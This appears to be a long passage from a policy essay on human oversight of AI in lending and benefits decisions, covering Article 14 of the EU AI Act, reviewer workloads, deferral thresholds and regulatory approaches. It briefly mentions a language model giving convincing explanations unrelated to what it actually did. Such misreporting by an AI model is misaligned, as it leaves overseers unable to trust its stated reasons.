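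*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappears if one counts only the studies from 2022 and 2023. But a much larger update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), suggests that newer systems have not solved the problem. The researchers used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI, and included 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (−0.35, or −0.20 without the outliers). The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, and peer-reviewed experiments usually lag behind the newest models. Still, the same pattern has now appeared in two almost entirely separate sets of studies.

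The experiments may understate how well people can work with AI, because most gave them no chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that only 10 had told participants whether their answers were right. When participants got both this feedback and explanations from the AI, the combination tended to beat the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (effect size 0.30, though the true effect could be zero). With explanations but no feedback, it clearly did worse (−0.31). No study varied feedback experimentally, so something else may explain the difference.

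If feedback does matter, loan officers will find it hard to improve, because they usually don't hear about bad loans until months later, or about wrong refusals at all.

Reviewing is also only one way to combine two judgements. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of doctors and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because they made different mistakes. An officer who has already seen the model's "decline" is less likely to make an independent judgement that could offset the model's mistakes. Having the officer record a provisional decision before seeing the model's may help.

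### Review as a licence for bad software

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other official texts. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress officials' discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. People tend to choose badly which recommendations to override, explanations can make them trust bad advice more, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

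Green also objects that review makes flawed software acceptable. An agency that wouldn't trust a program to decide alone can buy it anyway by promising that an official will check the results. In *State v. Loomis*, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, since a score can't improve sentencing without changing some sentences.

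The official who checks the results may also get the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that they protect the technology instead of a human. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought it had too much water. The control room had no direct display of the water level, and the tank they relied on gave a misleading reading. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters. Early headlines still blamed human error.

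The lender's clerk could easily end up in the same position. If a newspaper found a cruel refusal, the lender could point to the clerk's signature and to the handbook that let the clerk overrule the software. The managers who set the daily quota would be much harder to find in the records.

Green would require an agency to justify in writing both the software and the form of review, with evidence that the review works. The public would have to approve the plan before the agency could use the software.

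In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) defend human oversight, provided organisations design it deliberately and judge it by whether it reduces harm. They distinguish between taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it to get better results than the person or the system could alone. An organisation should know which of these it expects from its reviewers, because each requires different skills and information. For example, someone who can take over an application when the system stalls may still be bad at noticing when the system has handled one wrongly.

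Gaube and colleagues concede in this reply that oversight fails easily, and that bad design can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. Green accepts that better design could improve review somewhat. They seem to disagree mostly about what to do before anyone has measured the results, when Green would keep the software out of use. That seems right for decisions such as jailing someone, where a mistake does serious harm. But Green may be too pessimistic, since child-welfare workers who were free to disregard a risk score have achieved good results with it.

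### What Article 14 asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a design requirement for high-risk systems. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people who oversee it to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies.
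- Remain aware of automation bias.
- Interpret the output correctly.
- Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene, or stop the system safely.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that Article 26 requires the deployer to assign human review to competent, trained staff with enough authority. It also reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't in practice overturn its output.

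Article 14 does not specify how many cases an overseer may handle or what share of errors they should catch. A provider could supply a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and a working override button, and the lender could still give its clerk 240 files a day. The duty to enable people to "remain aware" of automation bias is especially weak, because someone can know about the bias and still have no time to open the file.

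*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites a stricter standard, under which an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and fitting intentions. Even if the software has every feature that Article 14 requires, a tired clerk may lack self-control, and one who gets a bonus for speed may have the wrong intentions.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, the article requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities. If each person independently catches 40 per cent of false matches, together they catch 64 per cent. They catch fewer if the same lookalikes fool them both.

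*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions an employer can answer, such as whether more than one person oversees each case and whether overseers can adjust a ranking outside a few predefined exceptions. An inspector could check the answers by watching someone work for a morning.

### Six hours and 240 cases

Suppose the lender's clerk has six hours a day, after meetings and breaks, to review 240 cases. That allows 90 seconds for each. If 2 per cent of the recommendations are wrong, the clerk receives an average of 4.8 wrong ones a day. A clerk who catches 40 per cent of them corrects 1.9 and lets 2.9 through.

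Now suppose that with six minutes a case, the clerk would catch 70 per cent. (Both catch rates are invented, and a real lender would have to measure its own.)

| Arrangement | Time per case | Wrong cases reviewed | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clerk reviews all 240 | 90 seconds | 4.8 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| One clerk reviews 60 at random | 6 minutes | 1.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| One clerk reviews 60 selected cases that include 80% of the errors | 6 minutes | 3.8 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
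| Four clerks review 60 each | 6 minutes | 4.8 | 3.4 | 1.4 |

Giving the clerk fewer cases lets more errors through if nobody chooses the cases well, because three-quarters of the errors then go out unreviewed. Reviewing 60 chosen cases catches more errors than a quick look at every case only if those 60 contain more than 57 per cent of the errors (40 divided by 70). Hiring three more clerks works best but costs four times as much.

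The table leaves out the clerk's own mistakes. About 235 recommendations are right each day. If the clerk wrongly overturns 1 per cent of them, that adds 2.4 errors, more than the 1.9 the clerk corrects at 90 seconds a case. Review would then make the lender's decisions slightly less accurate, which is one way a person and software together can do worse than the software alone.

However, an error count gives every error the same weight. If the clerk mostly reverses wrongful refusals and occasionally approves a bad loan, a lender or regulator might reasonably accept the extra errors.

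### Letting the model choose what people see

Learning to defer is a method for selecting the cases. A model learns from past cases both how to decide and when to pass a case to a person. In a simple version, it estimates the chance *m* that its own answer is wrong and the chance *h* that the person's would be. It refers the case when

*m* > *h* + *k*

where *k* is the cost of the person's time, expressed as the extra risk of error the organisation will accept to avoid a referral. Here *k* is 2 percentage points:

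| Applicant | Model's risk of error | Officer's risk of error | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady salary | 1% | 3% | Software |
| Irregular freelance income | 15% | 8% | Officer |
| Hardly any credit history | 30% | 32% | Software |

The third applicant's case is the most uncertain, but the system doesn't refer it to an officer because the officer would probably do no better than the system. A simpler system that referred every uncertain case would refer this one too.

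An organisation that uses this method gives the model authority to decide who gets a human decision. For everyone else, the transfer point is when the model keeps the case. Whoever sets *k* also has authority. If the lender raises *k* from 2 to 8 points to save on staff, the officer no longer decides the freelancer's application either, even though nothing about it has changed.

The most dangerous cases are those in which the model is confident but wrong. If it underestimates its errors for people who have recently moved from abroad, it will keep their applications instead of passing them to officers, who may never see enough of them to notice the errors. The estimates also depend on knowing which past decisions were right, and nobody knows which refusals were.

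The evidence for dividing work between people and AI is promising but indirect. In the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, experiments with some division of labour had better results, though other features of those experiments may explain this. In the 2024 review, only three experiments assigned separate subtasks in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance. Neither finding is a test of letting a model choose the cases.

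A lender that uses deferral should therefore choose some of the cases for review itself. It could send certain cases to an officer whatever the model estimates, such as refusals after a bankruptcy, and let any refused applicant ask for an officer's review. Officers should also check a random sample of the cases the model keeps. In the table of review arrangements, the 180 cases that nobody reviews each day include about one error. Checking ten of these cases a day would find roughly 12 errors in a working year, if the checkers missed none. That is enough to reveal a serious problem but probably not enough to compare groups of applicants.

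### How to measure a real review

The override rate is the easiest measure to collect, but a low rate can mean careful agreement as well as rubber-stamping. Green notes that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that the decision is in fact automated. If managers set an override target of 5 per cent for software that is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, reviewers would have to overturn correct decisions to meet it. Having an experienced officer re-examine a sample of both overrides and agreements is more useful, because it shows how often each was right.

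A very short time per case can show that a review was impossible, but a longer time doesn't show that the review was good, because the officer may have left the file open while doing something else. Recording which documents the officer opened helps a little.

The lender could measure directly how often the clerk catches errors by inserting made-up applications with wrong recommendations. Airports do something similar when they add images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real luggage. If the clerk catches 20 out of 50 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 40 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 26 to 54 per cent. With 200 planted errors, the range narrows to roughly 33 to 47 per cent. The errors should resemble real ones and be rare, since people who expect a trick in every tenth file may become unusually careful. The lender should also add made-up applications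 with correct recommendations, to see how often the clerk overturns those.

To measure the software's influence, the lender could hide its recommendation in some cases. Suppose officers agree with the software in 85 per cent of cases when they can't see its recommendation and 99 per cent when they can. The recommendation is probably changing their decision in at least 14 per cent of cases. Some of those changes may be improvements, so the lender would still have to check which decisions were right.

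Reviewers' freedom to disagree is harder to quantify. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding not harm a reviewer's career where managers measure throughput, and that training include cases known to be wrong. An inspector could compare the pay, targets and promotions of officers who often overrule the software with those of officers who rarely do, and could also ask officers in private whether they feel free to disagree. An officer may catch every planted error and still have little authority in practice if they are afraid to overrule a real recommendation.

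### Where review before the outcome can work

| Type | When a person can usefully review first | What has to replace review elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule automation | Serious outcomes, if the reviewer can reject the rule itself | Legal checks and tests of the rule, and correction of every affected case |
| Optimisation | Almost never for single choices | Hard limits, and audits of results over time |
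| Prediction | When cases are few and the reviewer has time and evidence beyond the score | Public thresholds, error audits and appeals |
| Content generation | Documents that someone signs and can check against sources | Tested sources and fixed wording for chatbots |
| Autonomous execution | Rare actions that are costly or irreversible | Narrow permissions, spending caps and delays |

Predictive systems are probably the best suited to case-by-case review, because each score concerns one person and an officer can look for facts the model lacks. Even so, the lender's 240 files a day would be too many to review this way. Most of the replacements for case-by-case review are forms of what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, in which people watch results across many cases and change the system. A person who does this well may have more control than one who signs every output, because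 correcting a bad threshold changes all later decisions. The correction comes too late for applicants who have already been refused, so they still need an appeal.

Agents make prior review especially hard because users have to supervise them while doing their own work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that constant approval requests tire users, and that relying on agents weakens the skills needed to supervise them. Experienced programmers, for instance, may treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. This is a position paper, and some of its evidence is self-reported, but the worry about skills is reasonable and applies to any office where software handles the ordinary cases. New staff would see only the difficult cases and never learn what a normal one looks like.

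Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses, rotating staff and working practices that preserve skills. The lender could have each officer decide a few ordinary applications a week without any software. This would keep officers in practice and let the lender measure how often they agree with the software when they can't see its answer.

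## Whether rules should follow the type of system, its use or its risk

Most law organises its rules by something other than the type of AI system, even though the safeguards that work for a risk score do little for an agent. The EU's AI Act sets rules mainly according to what a system is for, Britain's financial regulators hold a firm to the same standards whatever tools it uses, and driving law sets rules according to how much the machine does alone. There are good arguments for each approach, but each can leave gaps when an organisation expands a system one feature at a time.

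### Four ways to write the rules

Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues give the best reasons for writing rules by type, although they proposed a typology, not a law. Auditing a system means something different for each type, because an agency can read the coefficients of a simple model, can only test a black box from outside, and has to monitor an agent while it runs. A few existing rules follow type, such as the EU's duty to mark generated content and Singapore's framework for agents.

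The EU's AI Act bases its rules on use and risk. It bans some practices, puts heavy duties on a list of high-risk uses, requires disclosure for certain others, and leaves most systems alone. The argument for this approach is that the same software can be harmless in one use and do serious damage in another. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), whether a system falls within a listed use depends only on its intended purpose. Human involvement makes no difference at that stage, though it can help a provider claim one of the Act's exemptions.

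British financial regulators prefer technology-neutral rules. According to Freshfields, the Bank of England and the FCA neither prescribe nor prohibit particular technologies. The FCA relies on the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and on rules that make named senior managers personally accountable. These duties apply whether a firm uses a model or a spreadsheet. In City AM's *FCA doubles down on AI testing over regulation*, the FCA's Charlotte Clark says this approach means the regulator does "not have to rewrite rules every time a new technology emerges".

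Rules can also depend on how autonomous a system is, as they do in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act. In *The Mills Review*, a report for the FCA on AI in retail finance, Mills (2026) defends the technology-neutral approach but tests it against the five user roles defined by Feng and colleagues. Mills concludes that senior managers' accountability works well while AI assists or recommends, gets harder to exercise once people only approve what the AI has prepared, and comes under real strain when they only observe.

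Autonomy doesn't explain every problem Mills found. Even at the lowest level of autonomy, firms find it harder to manage their resilience to breakdowns, because many of them depend on the same few AI suppliers. The levels are also easy to confuse. In the original scheme, a level 3 agent leads the work and consults the user, but one of Mills's tables describes level 3 as "AI recommends, human decides". Lawmakers who wanted to impose new duties at level 3 would first have to decide which definition they meant.

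### A benefits office adds one feature at a time

Suppose a public benefits office buys a model that estimates the chance that a claim is wrong, and case handlers decide what to do with the score. Later the office starts automatically stopping payments on any claim that scores above 30 per cent. Then it starts using a language model to write the letters to claimants. Finally, it buys an agent that gathers evidence and closes cases.

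The FCA doesn't supervise benefits offices, so the technology-neutral column below is based on the assumption that they have a similar duty to pay people what they are owed, on time, and to give reasons.

| Step | Rules by type | Rules by use (AI Act) | Technology-neutral rules | Rules by autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | Tests of accuracy and of errors between groups | High-risk duties | Correct payments, with reasons | Light duties, since a person decides |
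| Threshold | A legal check of the new rule | Still high-risk | Same duty | Strict duties, since payments stop without a person |
| Letters | Checks against the case file | Possibly no high-risk duties for the letters | Same duty | Depends on whether anyone approves them |
| Agent | Narrow permissions, logs and delays | Still high-risk, with oversight to suit its autonomy | Same duty | The strictest duties |
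| What the rules could miss | How much is at stake | The change from advising to acting | Problems that haven't shown up in results | A lower threshold |

The AI Act does well at the first step. One of the European Commission's examples is software that flags benefit applications for investigation. It counts as high-risk even though a case handler takes over, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. But since the score is already high-risk, the threshold doesn't change its class. If the provider sold the score for people to read and the office added the threshold itself, much would depend on whether this was a "substantial modification", which would give the office a provider's duties. Many offices would probably think of it as a setting. (Article 22 of the GDPR would probably apply from this point, so the change wouldn't escape EU law altogether.)

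The draft deals less well with letters. A letter sent after a suspension doesn't influence the suspension, so the software that writes it may fall outside the high-risk use. Yet if the letter gives claimants 14 days to appeal when the law allows 30, some will lose their benefits because of it. The draft also exempts software that summarises medical reports for a case handler, because the handler must still review the relevant information in the reports. A handler who skips that review could miss facts that matter to the decision, just as the lender's officer never learned about the medical bills.

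At the last step, the office couldn't avoid the rules by buying the agent as separate components, because the European Commission would assess linked components together if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone.

Rules based on the type of system would require a suitable safeguard at most steps, provided they treated the threshold as a separate fixed rule. Rystrøm and colleagues' classes describe the model, so adding a threshold doesn't change a system's class. Rules based on type would also treat a score used to stop someone's rent money the same as one used to decide who gets a reminder.

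The technology-neutral duty is the only one of the four sure to cover something like Robodebt, whose averaging formula would probably not count as AI. Its weakness is that it can take effect too late, since Robodebt was unlawful from the start and still ran for years. The duty also depends on results being visible, and a claimant who gives up after a wrongful suspension may never appear in complaint figures.

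Rules based on autonomy cover both the threshold and the agent, but they can miss a change in where the threshold is set. Suppose 400 of the office's 20,000 claims score above 30 per cent and 1,300 score above 20 per cent. Lowering the threshold from 30 to 20 per cent would stop payments on another 900 claims without changing the type of system, its use or its level of autonomy.

### Labels and renewed review

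Each approach gives organisations a reason to describe their systems in a way that brings them under lighter rules. Under the draft guidelines, software that recommends whether to grant a benefit is high-risk even if a case handler decides, so calling it "decision support" wouldn't help the benefits office. Providers also can't rely on terms of service that exclude high-risk uses if their sales material promotes those uses. A provider that claims an exemption has to document its reasons and register the system, and authorities can fine providers that misclassify a system to avoid the rules.

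"Preparatory" might be a more useful label, since preparing for an assessment is one of the exempt tasks. The draft draws the line at evaluating the case. A chatbot that tells a case handler the claimant's age can be exempt, but one that answers legal questions about that claimant's eligibility can't. The line seems sensible, though it doesn't deal with omissions. The guidelines also aren't binding, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that there was no formal timetable for adopting them.

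Mills finds that companies increasingly call older rule-based workflows "agentic" even when the workflows involve little autonomy. A law that applied to whatever companies call an agent would therefore cover some very simple software.

Often the label was accurate at first and the system has changed since. The benefits office could deal with this by reviewing the system again whenever one of these things happens:

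- The software gains a new permission, such as changing payment records it could previously only read.
- A new threshold changes the number of people affected by more than 10 per cent since the last review. Counting from the last review prevents the office from avoiding the limit by lowering the threshold one point at a time.
- Case handlers start overruling the software much less often.

Suppose handlers see 500 recommendations a month and normally overrule 12 per cent of them, or 60. The number will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.12 × 0.88), or about 7. It would fall to 45 or fewer by chance in only about one month in forty, so it would be reasonable to look into the cause of a drop that large. The drop should lead to a review and not a penalty, because the model may simply have improved.

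EU law already has some triggers of this kind. Under the AI Act, an organisation that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. But if people override a system less often, its advice can become a decision without any change to the software or its stated purpose. Mills recommends that the FCA track how firms move towards approving and observing, which comes closer to covering such cases. The software should log these changes automatically and send them to an auditor, because the manager who lowered the threshold may not want to report it.

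### What administrative law suggests

Legislatures have long delegated decisions to agencies that know more than they do but may drift from the purpose they were given. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to American administrative law for ways to control such delegation. Caputo mainly discusses using AI to govern AI, for example to propose when a company must run full safety tests, but much of the comparison between agencies and AI also applies to the benefits office.

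Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and must be especially explicit when it delegates major questions. "Reduce fraud" would be a poor principle for the office's agent. A better one would be "close a case only if the documents settle whether the claimant is entitled, and pass all others to a handler". The office should probably apply this requirement more strictly than the American courts, which have not struck down a federal law for lacking an intelligible principle since the 1930s.

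In 2024 the Supreme Court also limited agencies' power to interpret their own authority by ending judicial deference to their readings of the laws they administer. By analogy, an AI agent that is unsure whether it may close a certain kind of case should have to ask.

Judges often can't tell whether an expert agency made the right choice, but they can check its procedure. The agency must consider the whole record and give its true reasons rather than plausible ones invented afterwards. The office could check quite easily whether the agent considered the record, for example by using a log to see if it opened a claimant's bank statement before closing the case. Checking the reasons is harder, because a language model can write a convincing explanation that had nothing to do with what it did. Caputo is hopeful that tools for inspecting a model's internal workings and its written reasoning could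 eventually give people more assurance than they get from human agencies.

American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before adopting it. If the office published its proposed threshold for comment, a charity that advises claimants might point out that seasonal workers' payslips often arrive late, which makes honest claims look suspicious. Caputo calls the comparison preliminary, and it is limited because a legislature can summon and question an agency's officials, but for an agent it would have to summon whoever chose to use it.

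### Decisions to keep for people

Caputo suggests that some matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI, may be too important to delegate without substantial human control. Some people would go further and reserve certain decisions for humans, however accurate the software becomes.

One reason is that accuracy is measured only against what someone has recorded, such as arrests rather than crimes. Another is that a parent who may lose a child has a claim to be heard by someone who can understand and be persuaded by their reasons, and who must answer for the decision. A third, political worry is that harsh decisions become easier to make in large numbers when no official has to make each one.

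The argument against this rule is that it leads to more wrong decisions. If officials wrongly end 8 in 100 benefits and software would wrongly end 3, reserving the decision for officials means that five more people in every 100 wrongly lose their income. The bail simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues suggests that such gaps could be large. Caputo adds that algorithms are often easier to correct than people once someone has found a fault. And a rushed official may be the decision-maker in name only, in which case the claimant gets neither a hearing nor the more accurate decision.

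For benefits, an office could avoid much of this conflict by letting software approve claims alone but requiring a person to hear the claimant before payments stop. Decisions to jail someone or remove a child from their family are harder, because no appeal can give back the lost time. It seems right to reserve those decisions for people even if they are somewhat less accurate than software, though the case for this weakens as the gap in accuracy grows.

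The choice of threshold is the strongest candidate for a decision to reserve for people, because it depends on values and a more accurate model doesn't improve it.

### What the rules cost

Rules about particular types of system go out of date quickly. Mökander and colleagues expect definitions based on a system's design, such as neural networks, to change sooner than those based on what a system can do. The AI Act became law in 2024, and by 2026 the EU had to add bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

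Lists of uses also create boundaries that someone has to interpret. The European Commission's draft on the listed uses alone runs to more than 140 pages. Under it, a system that scores people for ordinary loans is high-risk, but one intended only for travel loans is not, because a travel loan isn't an essential service. The hypothetical lender might need to show that nobody would use its travel-loan model for anything else. The AI Act's overlap with other laws creates more boundaries. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that machinery no longer comes directly under the Act, and that the Commission may limit how the Act applies where other product laws have similar requirements.

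General rules are shorter, but firms have to work out what they mean. Brusnahan reports in *CFA Institute calls for greater clarity from FCA's AI approach* that the institute, an association of investment professionals, supports the FCA's neutral approach but wants clearer definitions of "reasonable steps" and "meaningful oversight". Without these definitions, a firm could name a responsible manager and monitor customer outcomes but never ask at which step its software began to make decisions. The FCA's rules also apply only to activities it regulates. In Mills's consumer research, around 26 per cent of people trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and few realised that the usual routes to compensation wouldn't apply.

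### Use for strictness, type for safeguards

What a system is used for shows how much harm a mistake could do, and its type shows which safeguards could prevent the mistake. A sensible law could therefore use both. The benefits office might face requirements like these:

| Type | Low stakes: sending reminders | High stakes: stopping payments |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | A yearly accuracy check | A published threshold, error audits and a hearing |
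| Fixed rule | A test on unusual cases | Legal approval, and correction of every affected case |
| Generated letters | A monthly check of a sample | Fixed wording for amounts, deadlines and appeal rights |
| Agent | Logs and a limit on messages | No power to stop payments without a person's approval |

The legislature could set out in law which uses are regulated and how strictly, where they would change slowly, and let a regulator update the safeguards as the technology changed. A general duty to pay people correctly would still apply, so software outside the legal definition of AI would also be covered. Autonomy would matter mainly as a reason to review a system again. Changes to thresholds and override rates would also be reasons for a new review.

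This arrangement has drawbacks too. An office would have to classify each system twice, and could get either classification wrong, by mistake or on purpose. It would also have to classify each part of a mixed product, since an agent with narrow permissions can still send a letter with the wrong deadline. A small council might not have anyone able to do this, so the law should require vendors to supply the classification and the evidence for it. Regulators' guidance can also be weaker than legislation, because courts may not enforce it. The most important safeguards, such as the hearing before payments stop, should therefore be in the law, even though that makes them slower to change.
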